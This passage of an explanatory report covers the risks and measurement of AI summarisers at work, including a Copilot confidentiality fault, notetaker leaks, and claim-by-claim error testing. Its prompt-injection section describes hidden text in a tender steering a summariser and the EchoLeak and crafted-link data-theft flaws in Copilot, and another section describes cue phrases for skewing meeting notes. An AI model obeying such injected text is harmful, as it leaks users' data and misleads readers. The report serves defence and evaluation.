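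The dates come mainly from Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) and from The Stack, which saw Microsoft's alerts to customers.

- **21 January:** Customers first reported the fault, by most accounts. The Stack found it unclear whether Microsoft's date marks the first reports or an update that broke the rule.
- **3 February:** Microsoft logged the fault, identified a "code issue" and began to deploy a fix within three hours.
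- **10 February:** The fix was still spreading through Microsoft's servers.
- **About 17 February:** The news site BleepingComputer reported the fault, which had gone largely unnoticed until then. Microsoft's first alert had described Copilot as "improperly summarizing" emails, which sounds like a complaint about quality.
- **18 February:** Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected users.
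- **19 February:** Microsoft said it expected to finish the repair by its next update, due on the 24th.

Microsoft did not explain the code error any further. The labels were in place and companies had set up their rules correctly, but Copilot did not apply the rules to these two folders. Encryption would probably not have helped, because whoever encrypts an email keeps full rights to it, and people generally write their own drafts and sent messages. The DLP rule was therefore the only barrier.

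Microsoft later said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is probably true, because Copilot works with the permissions of the person asking, and people can open their own sent mail. No public evidence shows that anyone read a stranger's email. However, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, describes the access as unauthorised.

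But a DLP rule of this kind is meant to keep the text away from the AI, even when the user may already read the email. A company might need that because a client has forbidden it to process documents with AI, or because an NDA like the one with Reyes's firm does not cover the assistant. Such a company may have broken its promise even if only the email's author saw the summary. Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact", which is true only of the settings. Copilot can also put confidential text into a new document, where other people may read it.

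Microsoft did not tell The Stack whether information had crossed internal boundaries. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) notes that Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations were affected. Britain's National Health Service was one of the organisations that noticed the problem.

Customers were unlikely to discover the fault themselves. Tony Redmond, who runs Office 365 for IT Pros, had not noticed it in his own system until a reader pointed it out. Logs may not show which files Copilot has used either. In 2025 Microsoft patched a different flaw that let people use Copilot on sensitive files without leaving an audit record, and did not notify customers, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025).

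A company can test whether its rules work. Redmond sent a message labelled "Confidential" about a fictitious Project Bunny, then asked Copilot about the project. Because Microsoft had already repaired his system, Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. A company could plant similar messages in several mail folders and shared sites and ask Copilot about them every week. This would have caught the January fault, since every sent message is saved in Sent Items, but it would miss faults in places with no planted message. For the few files that must never reach an AI, double key encryption is safer, because the company holds one of the two keys and does not depend on Copilot to skip the file.

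### Summaries that reach the wrong people

Summaries can also leak after the software has written them. In September 2024 a venture capital firm used Otter to record a Zoom call with Alex Bilzerian, an engineer. Fortune (2024) reported that Otter then emailed him the transcript, including hours of private conversation after he had left, in which the investors discussed "strategic failures and cooked metrics". The investors apologised, but he dropped the deal. According to the AI Incident Database, Otter replied that the firm could have turned off automatic sharing. That is fair, but many hosts will share conversations by mistake if a product emails everyone by default.

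AI notetakers can also reveal private remarks to colleagues. *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* (Stoller, 2026) describes notetakers that stay on a call after some employees leave, record disparaging remarks by those who remain, and email the transcript to the whole team. If the remarks include a lawyer's advice and are sent to outsiders, the company could also lose privilege, the protection that keeps such advice confidential.

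An Ontario hospital had a privacy breach through an AI notetaker it had not approved, as Carters' *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* notes. A physician who had joined its meetings from a personal email address left in June 2023, but the organiser never removed that address from a recurring invitation. In September 2024 the physician installed Otter and gave it access to a personal calendar. On 23 September Otter joined the hospital's liver disease rounds on its own and recorded doctors discussing seven patients. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* reports that Otter emailed the summary, with a link to the full transcript, to all 65 people on the invitation. The hospital could have prevented the breach by requiring work addresses and removing leavers from invitations, or by having the host admit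 only people they recognised.

An AI assistant can show a summary to colleagues who don't have access to the source file. Channel Agent, an assistant for group channels in Microsoft Teams, checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel. If someone asks it to summarise a pricing file, colleagues who can't open the file may read the answer. It warns the user about this, and administrators can turn the agent off, but a data loss prevention (DLP) rule can't stop it from summarising files with sensitivity labels.

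For meetings, the most useful setting controls automatic distribution. The summary should go only to the organiser, who reads it and decides who else gets it. A link is better than an attachment because the company can withdraw a link. The host should end the call for everyone instead of just leaving, and should be able to stop the recording when the discussion turns to something sensitive. Joe Lazzarotti, an employment lawyer whom Stoller interviewed, also recommends deciding in advance which meetings to record.

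### Text written to steer the model

A summariser's model receives the company's instructions and the source as one stream of text, so a sentence in the source can act as an instruction. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness "prompt injection". A bidder could hide text in a tender to make a summariser praise the bid or leave out a condition.

The best-known flaws of this kind in Copilot let attackers steal data. Business of Tech (2026) describes EchoLeak, through which a malicious email could extract company data without any action by the user. In August 2026 Microsoft patched another flaw, discovered by the security firm Varonis, in which a specially made link could also expose sensitive data, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). An injected instruction can reach only what the user's account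 can open, so reviewing permissions also limits the damage from an attack.

Vendors can strip out hidden text, mark outside material as untrusted and filter phrases that look like instructions. These measures help, but models still can't reliably separate instructions from ordinary content, so some attacks will get through. A company can also stop the summariser from sending messages or opening links while it reads outside documents. This prevents data theft even when the model is fooled, but the summary could still be skewed. If it were a summary of a tender, the buyer would have to open the tender to notice.

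### Speaking for the notetaker

People in a meeting can influence the summary without hidden text. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, call this "AI summarization optimization", after the search engine optimisation that websites use to rank higher. A participant can do this by saying "key takeaway" or "action item", keeping the point short, repeating it, and making it early or as the topic changes. One of their examples is "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun."

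It could work because many notetakers produce sections under headings such as "Key Takeaways", and remarks that echo a heading are more likely to end up under it. Models also tend to give more weight to the start and end of a text, which fits the finding by Ramnath and colleagues that summaries most often left out turns in the middle of a conversation. However, the essay reports no tests on meeting products and no company cases, and some of the research behind it concerns older models. It is unknown how much a well-placed phrase changes a current notetaker's summary.

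Stating a decision clearly is good practice because it helps the notetaker record it correctly. But phrasing can do harm if it makes one side's claim look like the meeting's conclusion. If Reyes ends the supplier call with "the key takeaway is that the coating isn't the cause", the summary may present that as something both sides agreed on. Checking the summary against the transcript might not expose the error, because Reyes did say it.

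Evron and Schneier list technical defences, such as giving less weight to cue phrases and repetition, or more weight to certain speakers according to their role. Each could make an honest summary worse. If an engineer raised the same safety concern three times because nobody answered, the concern would get less weight, and weighting by role would favour managers. Simpler measures seem better. The company can set the notetaker to attribute claims to speakers, as in "Reyes said the coating was not the cause". The chair can also read out the decisions before the call ends, which takes a minute or two and gives Shah a chance to object that the cause is still open.

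## Measuring the error rate on the company's own records

Published error rates vary too widely to predict how accurate an AI summariser will be in a particular office, so a company has to test it on its own records. The test has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of real records of each type.
2. List the points that matter in each record before anyone reads its summary.
3. Produce the summaries with the settings that staff will use, and split each one into single claims.
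4. Have two people, working separately, mark every claim against the source.
5. Record omissions separately, and grade each error and omission by the harm it could do.

### Choosing records and listing what matters

AI summaries of supplier calls, policies and scanned forms go wrong in different ways, so each type of record needs its own sample and its own error rate. The samples should be random, because a department asked for examples will tend to send tidy ones. Zhong and colleagues found that 254 of 2,178 Webex meetings from one month (about one in nine) had both a poor transcript and heavy noise, and a hand-picked sample could easily include none of these. Test records need the same legal clearance as any others, and the company has to keep the source records until the summaries have been checked.

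Someone who would use the summary at work should write the list of points. For the supplier call, Lindt knows which price terms matter and Shah knows which connector facts matter. The list should contain the decisions, amounts, dates, conditions, owners and objections that a reader would need. The writer has to finish it before reading the summary, because someone who has already read a fluent summary will probably assume that the points in it are the important ones.

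A model can draft the list to save time, but one draft is not enough. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a list for the city council meetings in their test, then compared the two drafts. On average, about 16 items matched fully, and nearly 14 more appeared in only one draft. A second look kept almost all of those, so either model alone would have missed many points that belonged there.

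### Marking one claim at a time

A claim is the smallest statement that can be right or wrong by itself. "Reyes will send a full report by the 14th" contains two claims, one about the report and one about its date.

Checking a summary claim by claim takes longer than giving it a single verdict, but people who give single verdicts let errors through. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful as a whole. Under the usual rule, one false sentence should fail the summary. Five models graded each sentence separately. On two of the collections, the human labels followed the average sentence grade more closely than the worst one, whichever model did the grading. The pattern was weaker on the other two. They then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and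 61 were wrong. The same leniency appeared within sentences, which is the reason to check each claim separately.

Markers need a separate category for claims that can be verified only with knowledge from outside the source. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus collecting his sixth green jacket. A summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times, which is right, but only someone who knows golf can tell. Two trained annotators used a decision tree to classify 2,044 summary sentences. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unsupported, and across the models about 9% depended on outside knowledge. Counting that category as errors could more than double a reported rate, so the company should report it separately. The 30-day payment term in the supplier summary would belong there if the Leeds order turned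 out to say 30 days.

Paying outsiders to do the marking is a poor way to save money. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested short descriptions that a language model had written from hotel listings for the travel company trivago. They hired 124 online workers, ran three pilots, offered bonuses for careful work and spent almost £800. Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, one of which described a hotel in Dubai with views of the Hudson River. The marking was worse for longer listings, apparently because workers marked a statement as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the text. Most company records are far longer than a hotel listing, so markers need a searchable source and should quote the passage that supports or contradicts each claim.

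### Severity and omissions

trivago's own experts reviewed 60 of the errors that the workers had marked and graded them by what a customer would do. They found that 32 were not errors at all. Of the rest, 13 would probably cause no complaint, 13 might cause a complaint, and 2 could lead to a demand for compensation or damage the company's reputation.

An office can build a similar scale based on what a reader might do next, counting an error as serious if it could lead someone to pay, sign, ship, promise or dismiss wrongly. Mistakes that look alike can then be rated differently. When Liu and colleagues had models summarise their own paper, Claude's summary gave the number of language measures as eight instead of seven, a minor error. GPT's summary named Claude as the model closest to the human writers, when it was GPT, which would have misled a reader choosing a model.

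Omissions should be counted separately. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), a study of summaries of mental health records, all 52 summaries got the top grade for faithfulness, yet about half of the medical concepts in the sources were missing. Many of those may not have belonged in a summary, so someone who knows the work has to list the points a summary should include. The checker also needs the source document. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a test in which physicians who reviewed clinical notes without the source caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers had planted.

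### The three measures and a worked example

The marks feed three measures. Zhong and colleagues define them for meetings, but they work for any record.

- **Claim accuracy** = correct claims ÷ all claims in the summary
- **Coverage** = listed points that appear in the summary ÷ all listed points
- **Completeness** = the sum of the detail scores of the covered points ÷ the number of covered points

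A detail score from 0 to 1 measures how much of a covered point the summary kept. The flawed summary of the supplier call splits into ten claims.

| Claim | Mark |
|---|---|
| The price is now £4.80 a unit | Correct |
| The supplier will lower it to £4.60 | Wrong, since this needs an order of 50,000 a year |
| Payment is due in 30 days | Not in the transcript |
| Lindt accepted the offer | Wrong |
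| Connectors in the March batch cracked | Correct |
| The supplier traced the cracks to the coating | Wrong |
| The supplier will send a full report | Correct |
| The report will come by the 24th | Wrong |
| Shipments from that line stop until the buyers have read it | Correct |
| Reyes offered to stop them | Wrong |

Four claims out of ten are correct, so claim accuracy is 40%. Suppose Lindt and Shah had listed seven points.

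| Point | In the summary? | Detail score |
|---|---|---|
| £4.60 a unit for 50,000 a year | Yes | 0.5 |
| Payment as for the Leeds order | No | |
| Lindt undecided until finance has seen the offer | No | |
| Reyes says the coating is not the cause | No | |
| Full report by the 14th | Yes | 0.5 |
| No shipments from that line until the buyers have read the report | Yes | 1 |
| Do not fit the remaining March connectors | No | |

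Coverage is 3 ÷ 7, or 43%. Completeness is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 3, or 67%, which is higher only because it excludes the four missing points. A summary that reported the shipments perfectly and nothing else would score 100% for completeness and 14% for coverage.

The results depend on choices that the company has to make in advance. If Lindt adds an eighth point, that the price comes up again on Thursday, coverage falls to 38%. If the markers grade whole sentences, accuracy is zero, because each of the three sentences contains an error. None of the three measures shows that the missing warning about the March connectors is the most dangerous fault, so the company should also report the number of serious errors and omissions per summary.

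### When two markers disagree

Agreement between markers is easy to overstate when errors are rare. If two people each pass 95% of claims without reading them, they will agree on about 90% of the claims by chance (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If these two markers had agreed on 94% of claims, their kappa would be only 0.37.

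Annotators can agree well when the question is narrow. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), two annotators compared 300 short answers with reference answers and agreed on 90% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. Agreeing on omissions is much harder, because annotators have to agree on what matters. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that software had picked out from 25 summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both did for only 71.

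Low agreement usually means the instructions are unclear. Ding and colleagues had annotators study standard examples and pass a quiz on hard cases, and a second person reviewed every mark. A company can do this on a smaller scale by having both people mark the same five summaries, discuss every difference, and rewrite the instructions before the real test starts. After that, a third person who knows the subject settles the remaining disputes. The company should record the number of disputes, because a 2% error rate is hard to trust if the markers disagreed on 8% of the claims.

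A model can help as an extra marker, with a person deciding whether its objections are right. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), reviewers re-examined cases where models and human annotators had disagreed about summaries. They mostly sided with the models, especially when a model quoted the passage behind its judgment. Models also make mistakes when judging summaries, so they shouldn't replace both people in this test.

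### Cisco's test of its own meetings

The closest published example of such a test comes from the Webex team at Cisco. In April 2026 Zhong and colleagues scored summaries of 114 meetings: 34 city council sessions, 58 White House press briefings and 22 internal company meetings. GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 wrote the summaries from identical instructions, and a later run added GPT-5.4. GPT-5 split the summaries into claims. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 then compared the claims with a list of the meeting's points, and the researchers averaged the two models' scores. The results for the 22 internal meetings follow.

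| Model | Claim accuracy | Completeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.4 (later run) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

In the original test, GPT-5.1 covered the most points but GPT-5 mini was slightly more accurate. Part of the reason is that a longer summary leaves less out but has more chances to be wrong. GPT-5.1 made about 40 claims per summary and missed about one listed point, while GPT-4.1 mini made 28 claims and missed five. The differences in coverage were clear, but the differences in accuracy were too small to be statistically significant, even over 113 meetings.

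A true claim counted as an error if it was missing from the list of points, and software wrote most of the lists, so an accuracy of 0.70 doesn't mean that 30% of the statements were false. This scoring rule probably explains why accuracy fell to between 0.42 and 0.47 for the press briefings although coverage stayed high. The summaries of those briefings made about 1.4 claims for every listed point, against about one for the internal meetings. For one briefing the judges marked, on average, 31 of 48 claims as missing from the list and none as contradicting it. Zhong and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that the list was too coarse, but the scores can't show how many of the 31 were true.

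The internal figures are more trustworthy because people reviewed and corrected all 22 lists and because those lists were longer, with about 36 points per meeting. The real share of false claims was probably still below 30%, but nobody knows by how much. A company can avoid this problem by checking claims against the transcript and using the list only to measure coverage.

The scores also depended on the judge. The two judges' accuracy scores for the same summary typically differed by between 0.11 and 0.14, with Claude scoring higher. On the council meetings, they disagreed about which model was the most accurate. Zhong and colleagues also tried a judge that gave each summary one overall grade, and it scored the original internal summaries between 0.92 and 0.98 for accuracy. That judge was a different model, so the grading method was not the only thing that changed. Still, a vendor could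 describe the same summaries as 70% or 98% accurate without making up a figure, so a buyer should ask what unit was graded, against what, and by whom.

### What a leaderboard rate means

Buyers often use public leaderboards instead of testing models on their own records. The best known for summaries belongs to Vectara, a company that sells software for finding and correcting hallucinations. Vectara asks each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology, in at most a fifth of the article's length and using only its text. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score under 0.5.

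That rate is the share of summaries that contain an error, so it can't be compared with claim accuracy. If each claim in a 20-claim summary had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 18% of summaries would contain an error. The rate also leaves out refusals, so a model could improve its rate by declining to summarise hard articles. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarised. Omissions don't count as errors, so short, cautious summaries have an advantage.

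Vectara's first leaderboard used about 1,000 articles, and by 2025 the best models had nearly the same scores on it. The newer set has articles of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), and about half are complex texts, such as a chip manual's startup instructions. The same models did much worse on this set, and their error rates rose with length and complexity. A good score on short news articles is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will summarize a 60-page supplier agreement.

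When Vectara launched the new board in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. A strong general model therefore isn't automatically a faithful summariser, at least by this detector. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so a buyer should check the current table on Vectara's site and which version of the model the product uses.

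A different detector can give quite different error rates. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper from Vectara, introduced FaithJudge, a model that grades a summary after being shown errors people marked in other summaries of the same article. Its grades matched human judgments better than those of earlier automatic methods. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports error rates of 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, far above their rates on Vectara's original leaderboard. The two leaderboards also use different texts and tasks, so the detector explains only some of the gap. Leaderboards are useful for choosing two or three models to test, but the final choice should be based on tests with the company's own records.

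### Comparing a summariser with human writers

An AI's error rate is easier to judge against the alternative, which is usually a colleague's summary. Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, made that comparison in a trial that Amazon Web Services ran for it between 15 January and 16 February 2024. Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, and ASIC staff each summarised public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Five assessors scored both sets of summaries without knowing that AI was involved.

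*Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (Information Age, 2024) reports that the human summaries earned 61 of 75 points and the machine's 35. The assessors' comments are more useful than the scores, and interest.co.nz quotes them in *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good*. One machine summary opened with a minor recommendation on government procurement, which wasn't the submission's focus. Another wrongly presented legal professional privilege as a conflict of interest. The assessors generally thought such summaries could create work, because staff would have to check them or return to the original.

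The result is dated, since Llama 2 was already behind better models when the trial ended. The team also had only a week to tune it. Some of the gap came from one task, finding references to ASIC in long documents. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* notes that this task was known to be especially hard for such models. The blinding was imperfect, as three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected an AI was involved. *Green summarisation*, from the British environment department Defra, says that the department's own earlier trials found language models' summaries to be of high quality.

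ASIC's design is still worth copying. ASIC used a real task, set criteria that mattered to its work, and had subject experts score human and machine summaries together. A company could include ten summaries written by colleagues in its own test and mark them by the same rules. Those will contain errors too, so leaving them out would hold the AI to a higher standard than the company's own staff meet.

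### How many summaries to test

If the company checks 30 summaries and finds no serious errors, a true serious-error rate of nearly 10% is still just plausible. At a rate of 10%, a sample of 30 would contain no serious errors about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). To find the highest plausible rate *p* after *n* summaries without a serious error, statisticians solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives a rate close to 3 ÷ *n* for large samples.

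| Summaries with no serious error | Highest true rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If a company checks 100 summaries and finds three serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%.

These figures assume a random sample of the records staff will use the summariser on. They also count summaries rather than claims. Thirty summaries with 30 claims each don't amount to 900 independent tests, because one bad transcript can spoil many claims. Even if every summary had been free of serious errors, Cisco's 22 internal meetings would have been too few to rule out a serious-error rate of 13%.

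Choosing between two products also takes a large sample, unless one is much better. The widest accuracy gap in Cisco's test was between GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-4.1 mini did better on 69 meetings and worse on 43, and even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Marking 300 summaries claim by claim would take two people weeks. A company can save time by marking about 30 in full and checking several hundred more with a few yes-or-no questions about serious errors. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) used three such questions on 522 cases: whether the notes covered the customer's issue, whether they recorded what the agent had promised, and whether they were true to the conversation. For supplier calls, the questions might be whether every price has its conditions, whether the summary reports any agreement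 that nobody made, and whether it includes every safety instruction. If this is too much work, the company can check the large sample only for the records where an error would do the most harm, and use summaries of the others only to find the relevant parts of the source.

### Testing again when the model changes

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions and record type that was tested. Vendors replace the model behind a product when a better one comes out, and the customer may notice only a change in style. A newer model may be better on one measure and no better on another, as GPT-5.1 was in Cisco's test. The contract should require the vendor to name the model version and give notice before changing it.

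Retesting takes less work than the first test because the company already has the sources and the lists of points. It runs the same records through the new version, marks the new summaries and compares the two versions record by record. Each round should also include some new records, because a team that has adjusted its instructions to suit the old set will see better results on that set than staff get in daily use. The company should also retest when it changes the summary template, when the vendor changes the speech recognition, or when a department starts using the tool on a new kind of document.

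Between tests, user feedback can reveal sudden changes. Cisco saw the thumbs-up rate for its meeting notes rise from roughly 69% to 81% over two months, and it adds problem meetings to its test set. Readers who missed the meeting will report few errors, though, so a company should also check a few randomly chosen summaries for errors every month.

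## Summarising meetings

Software has more chances to make errors when summarising a meeting than a document, because it has to transcribe the meeting before it can look for decisions and tasks.

### From sound to words

Speech recognition works well when one person talks into a nearby microphone and much worse when several people talk across a room. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews two competitions in which nine research teams entered 32 systems. The error rate counts every missing, added or wrong word, and a word credited to the wrong speaker counts as two errors. On office meetings of about six minutes, with four to eight people around one device, the best system had an error rate of about 11% and the worst about 70%. On recordings of dinner parties, every system had an error rate above 30%.

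Porada and colleagues measured word error rates of 10% for the Gemini system and 16% for the OpenAI one in their simulated meetings. These rates don't count words credited to the wrong speaker as errors. A typical meeting in these simulations has about 2,900 words, so the Gemini system would make roughly 290 errors and the OpenAI one 470.

Many such errors are harmless, like a lost "um" or "the". But about two thirds of the mistakes analysed in the OpenAI transcripts involved names, numbers and dates, or technical terms, which minutes depend on. These are hard to transcribe because a rare name often sounds like something more common. In one transcript, "pacs.008", a type of payment message, became "PAX eight". On the supplier call, "fifty thousand" could become "fifteen thousand", and "It isn't the coating" could become "It's in the coating".

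Some speech recognisers also produce text when nobody is speaking. They have learned from captioned audio what people tend to say next, and may insert it during a pause or background noise. In 2024 a team led by Allison Koenecke reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested, more often for people who paused for longer. Cutting out the silences before transcription reduces the problem. Someone who replays the audio could notice that nobody was speaking at that point, but the summary doesn't show this.

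Speech recognition is also worse for some accents and dialects. In a 2020 test led by Koenecke, five large companies' recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. The products have improved since then, but a company shouldn't assume the gap has closed. When it tests a notetaker on its own meetings, it should report errors separately for colleagues and suppliers whose accents the software may handle badly.

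### Who said it

To separate the speakers, the software has to work out how many people are talking. Cornell and colleagues found that a wrong count does more damage than other mistakes in separating speakers because the later steps build on it. If the count is too low, two people share a label, and if it is too high, one person's remarks are split between two labels. It is hard to tune software for every setting. One of the competitions' two reference systems undercounted speakers in the short office meetings and the other undercounted them at the dinner parties, and adjustments that helped in one setting tended to hurt in the other.

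Software that separates the voices correctly still has to replace "Speaker 2" with a name. In a test by Porada and colleagues, two systems working from audio alone gave a person the same name from one meeting to the next only about a quarter of the time. That would make it hard to follow someone's tasks through a long project.

### What a summary repairs and what it hides

A language model can correct many transcription errors because people repeat themselves. If a transcript has "coding" once and "coating" four times, the model will probably write "coating". But a price or deadline may come up only once, leaving the model nothing to compare it with.

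Cornell and colleagues tested how well this repair works. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write eight summaries of about 200 words from each team's transcript of each office meeting, and GPT-4o graded the summaries against the correct transcripts. The grades varied much less than the transcripts' error rates. Summaries of transcripts with only about half the words right scored roughly as well as summaries of transcripts with about 80% right.

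This could mean that the model recovered what people had meant, or that the grades were too coarse to reflect the damage. Both are probably true. Grades for factual consistency fell as word errors rose, with a moderate correlation of −0.54, while grades for fluency hardly changed. The researchers also deliberately damaged some correct transcripts. Deleting half the words at random clearly lowered the grades, but the researchers don't list assigning speaker labels at random, with every word kept, among the changes that clearly did so. A summary of a transcript with random speaker labels could easily credit Reyes's offer to Lindt, so these grades seem a poor test of who promised what.

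Cornell and colleagues conclude that a summary is a poor guide to the quality of its transcript, so minutes that read sensibly are weak evidence that the software transcribed the meeting correctly. If the transcript of the supplier call has "Payment same as the leads order", anyone reading that line would see that something is wrong, but a summariser might turn it into "Payment terms stay the same", which looks fine.

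Vague summaries make errors harder to notice. In early trials, when the researchers didn't tell the model to say who had said what, the summaries were so general that none of the grades reflected the transcription errors. A company should therefore have its notetaker include names, amounts and dates, even though this produces more visible mistakes, because people then have a chance to correct them.

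### Giving the notetaker names, documents and voices

*OSynth* was designed to show how much a notetaker improves when it has information about the organisation. Porada and colleagues ran 238 of the fictional meetings through each system three times, first with only the audio, then adding the system's own notes from earlier meetings, and finally adding the staff list, emails, slides, agendas and a short voice sample from each speaker.

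| Measure | OpenAI, audio only | OpenAI, everything | Gemini, audio only | Gemini, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 16% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Numbers and dates captured | 68% | 88% | 96% | 98% |
| Technical terms captured | 68% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Tasks with the right owner | 49% | 69% | 7% | 63% |
| Same name for a speaker across meetings | 22% | 48% | 27% | 35% |

The two systems' scores for task owners aren't comparable, because partly correct names earned credit for OpenAI and not for Gemini.

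Notes from earlier meetings made almost no difference by themselves. For one task, the OpenAI system named the owner as "Bevan" when it had only the audio and as "Devin" when it also had its old notes. It wrote the correct name, "Devon Ashby", only when it had the staff list and the other files. An archive of uncorrected summaries is therefore unlikely to improve the next summary much.

In a separate run on 50 meetings, the researchers tested the documents and the voice samples individually on the OpenAI system. The documents raised the share of numbers and dates it captured from 64% to 98%, while the voice samples didn't help with numbers. The share of tasks with the right owner rose from 52% to 70% with voice samples, 75% with documents and 79% with both. A company that wants to avoid collecting voiceprints can get most of this improvement from documents alone.

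Background information did little for fillers, small grammatical words and ordinary words that the software misheard. A lost "isn't" probably belongs in this group.

The finding on numbers is harder to interpret. Elsewhere in the paper, Porada and colleagues write that number errors benefited less because the files contained few figures, which doesn't fit a rise from 64% to 98%. Many of the recovered numbers may have been part of identifiers like "pacs.008" that appear in project documents. No file could help with a price that Reyes first mentions on the call.

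The study comes from Otter.ai staff, and its synthetic voices sound more like reading aloud than conversation. The same software generated the files and the meetings from a single plan, and the files have no typos. In a real company, last month's email might still give the old price of £4.80, and a notetaker that relies on the email could wrongly change the £4.60 said in the meeting. The experiment didn't test for this. In a check on eight real recorded meetings, using only the titles and earlier notes as background raised the Gemini system's faithfulness score from 3.50 to 3.63 out of 5, but eight meetings are too few to tell much from such a small change.

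### Decisions, owners and deadlines

Even with a perfect transcript, the model has to infer what the meeting settled. People rarely announce a decision, and they say "we should look at that" without saying who will. "Thursday" is ambiguous without the date of the meeting. In one *OSynth* meeting, a manager asks when Devon, who isn't there, will have something to review. A colleague replies, "End of week realistically." A summariser could easily record that guess as a deadline Devon has never heard of.

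Ramnath and colleagues sorted errors like these into ten categories. The table applies the categories to the supplier call and lists where each one was most common in their 192 summaries.

| Category | Example from the supplier call | Where it was most common |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Shah halted shipments, so Reyes promised a report | Middle of the summary |
| Missed turn | No mention of the remaining March connectors | Middle of the conversation |
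| Wrong speaker | Reyes asked for shipments to stop | Middle of the summary |
| Assumed identity | "She", for a speaker whose gender nobody mentioned | Never found |
| Claim told as fact | The coating is not the cause | Start of the summary |
| Wrong link | A report on the price by the 14th | Middle of the summary |
| Changed meaning | Lindt will take the offer | Middle of the summary |
| Invented remark | Reyes apologised for the cracks | End of the summary |
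| Added explanation | Finance must approve because the order is so large | End of the summary |
| Missed detail | £4.60, without the 50,000 units | Not reported |

About 70% of the summaries contained at least one false or invented statement, not counting speakers' claims that were reported as fact. About a quarter put speaking turns in the wrong order or credited a remark to the wrong person. Invented statements were concentrated at the end because the model often ended with a comment of its own, so there is some reason to doubt the last sentence of a meeting summary.

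Ramnath and colleagues also asked models to find the errors. GPT-5 detected missed turns with 83% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, but detected changed meanings with only 55% accuracy. Asking a model to check the minutes may therefore reveal a missing topic, but it's much less likely to reveal that "I'd be inclined to take that" was recorded as an acceptance.

These percentages don't transfer to company meetings. The conversations were short chats between one person and a chatbot, a 2024 model (Llama 3.3) wrote the summaries, and the annotators were strict. A current model would probably make fewer errors on the same chats, but an hour-long meeting of six people gives a model many more chances to confuse speakers and the order of events. The categories are still useful as a list of errors to look for.

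### Evidence from clinics and social work

Doctors and social workers have used AI notetakers on a large scale, and errors in the notes these tools produce can hurt people. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province chose its approved AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the medical note. Supply Ontario, the purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The auditor reviewed the assessors' comments on the 20 approved vendors.

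All 20 vendors' notes contained at least one kind of error. Nine vendors' notes included material that was not in the recordings, such as a referral for therapy, blood tests or a finding of "no masses". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

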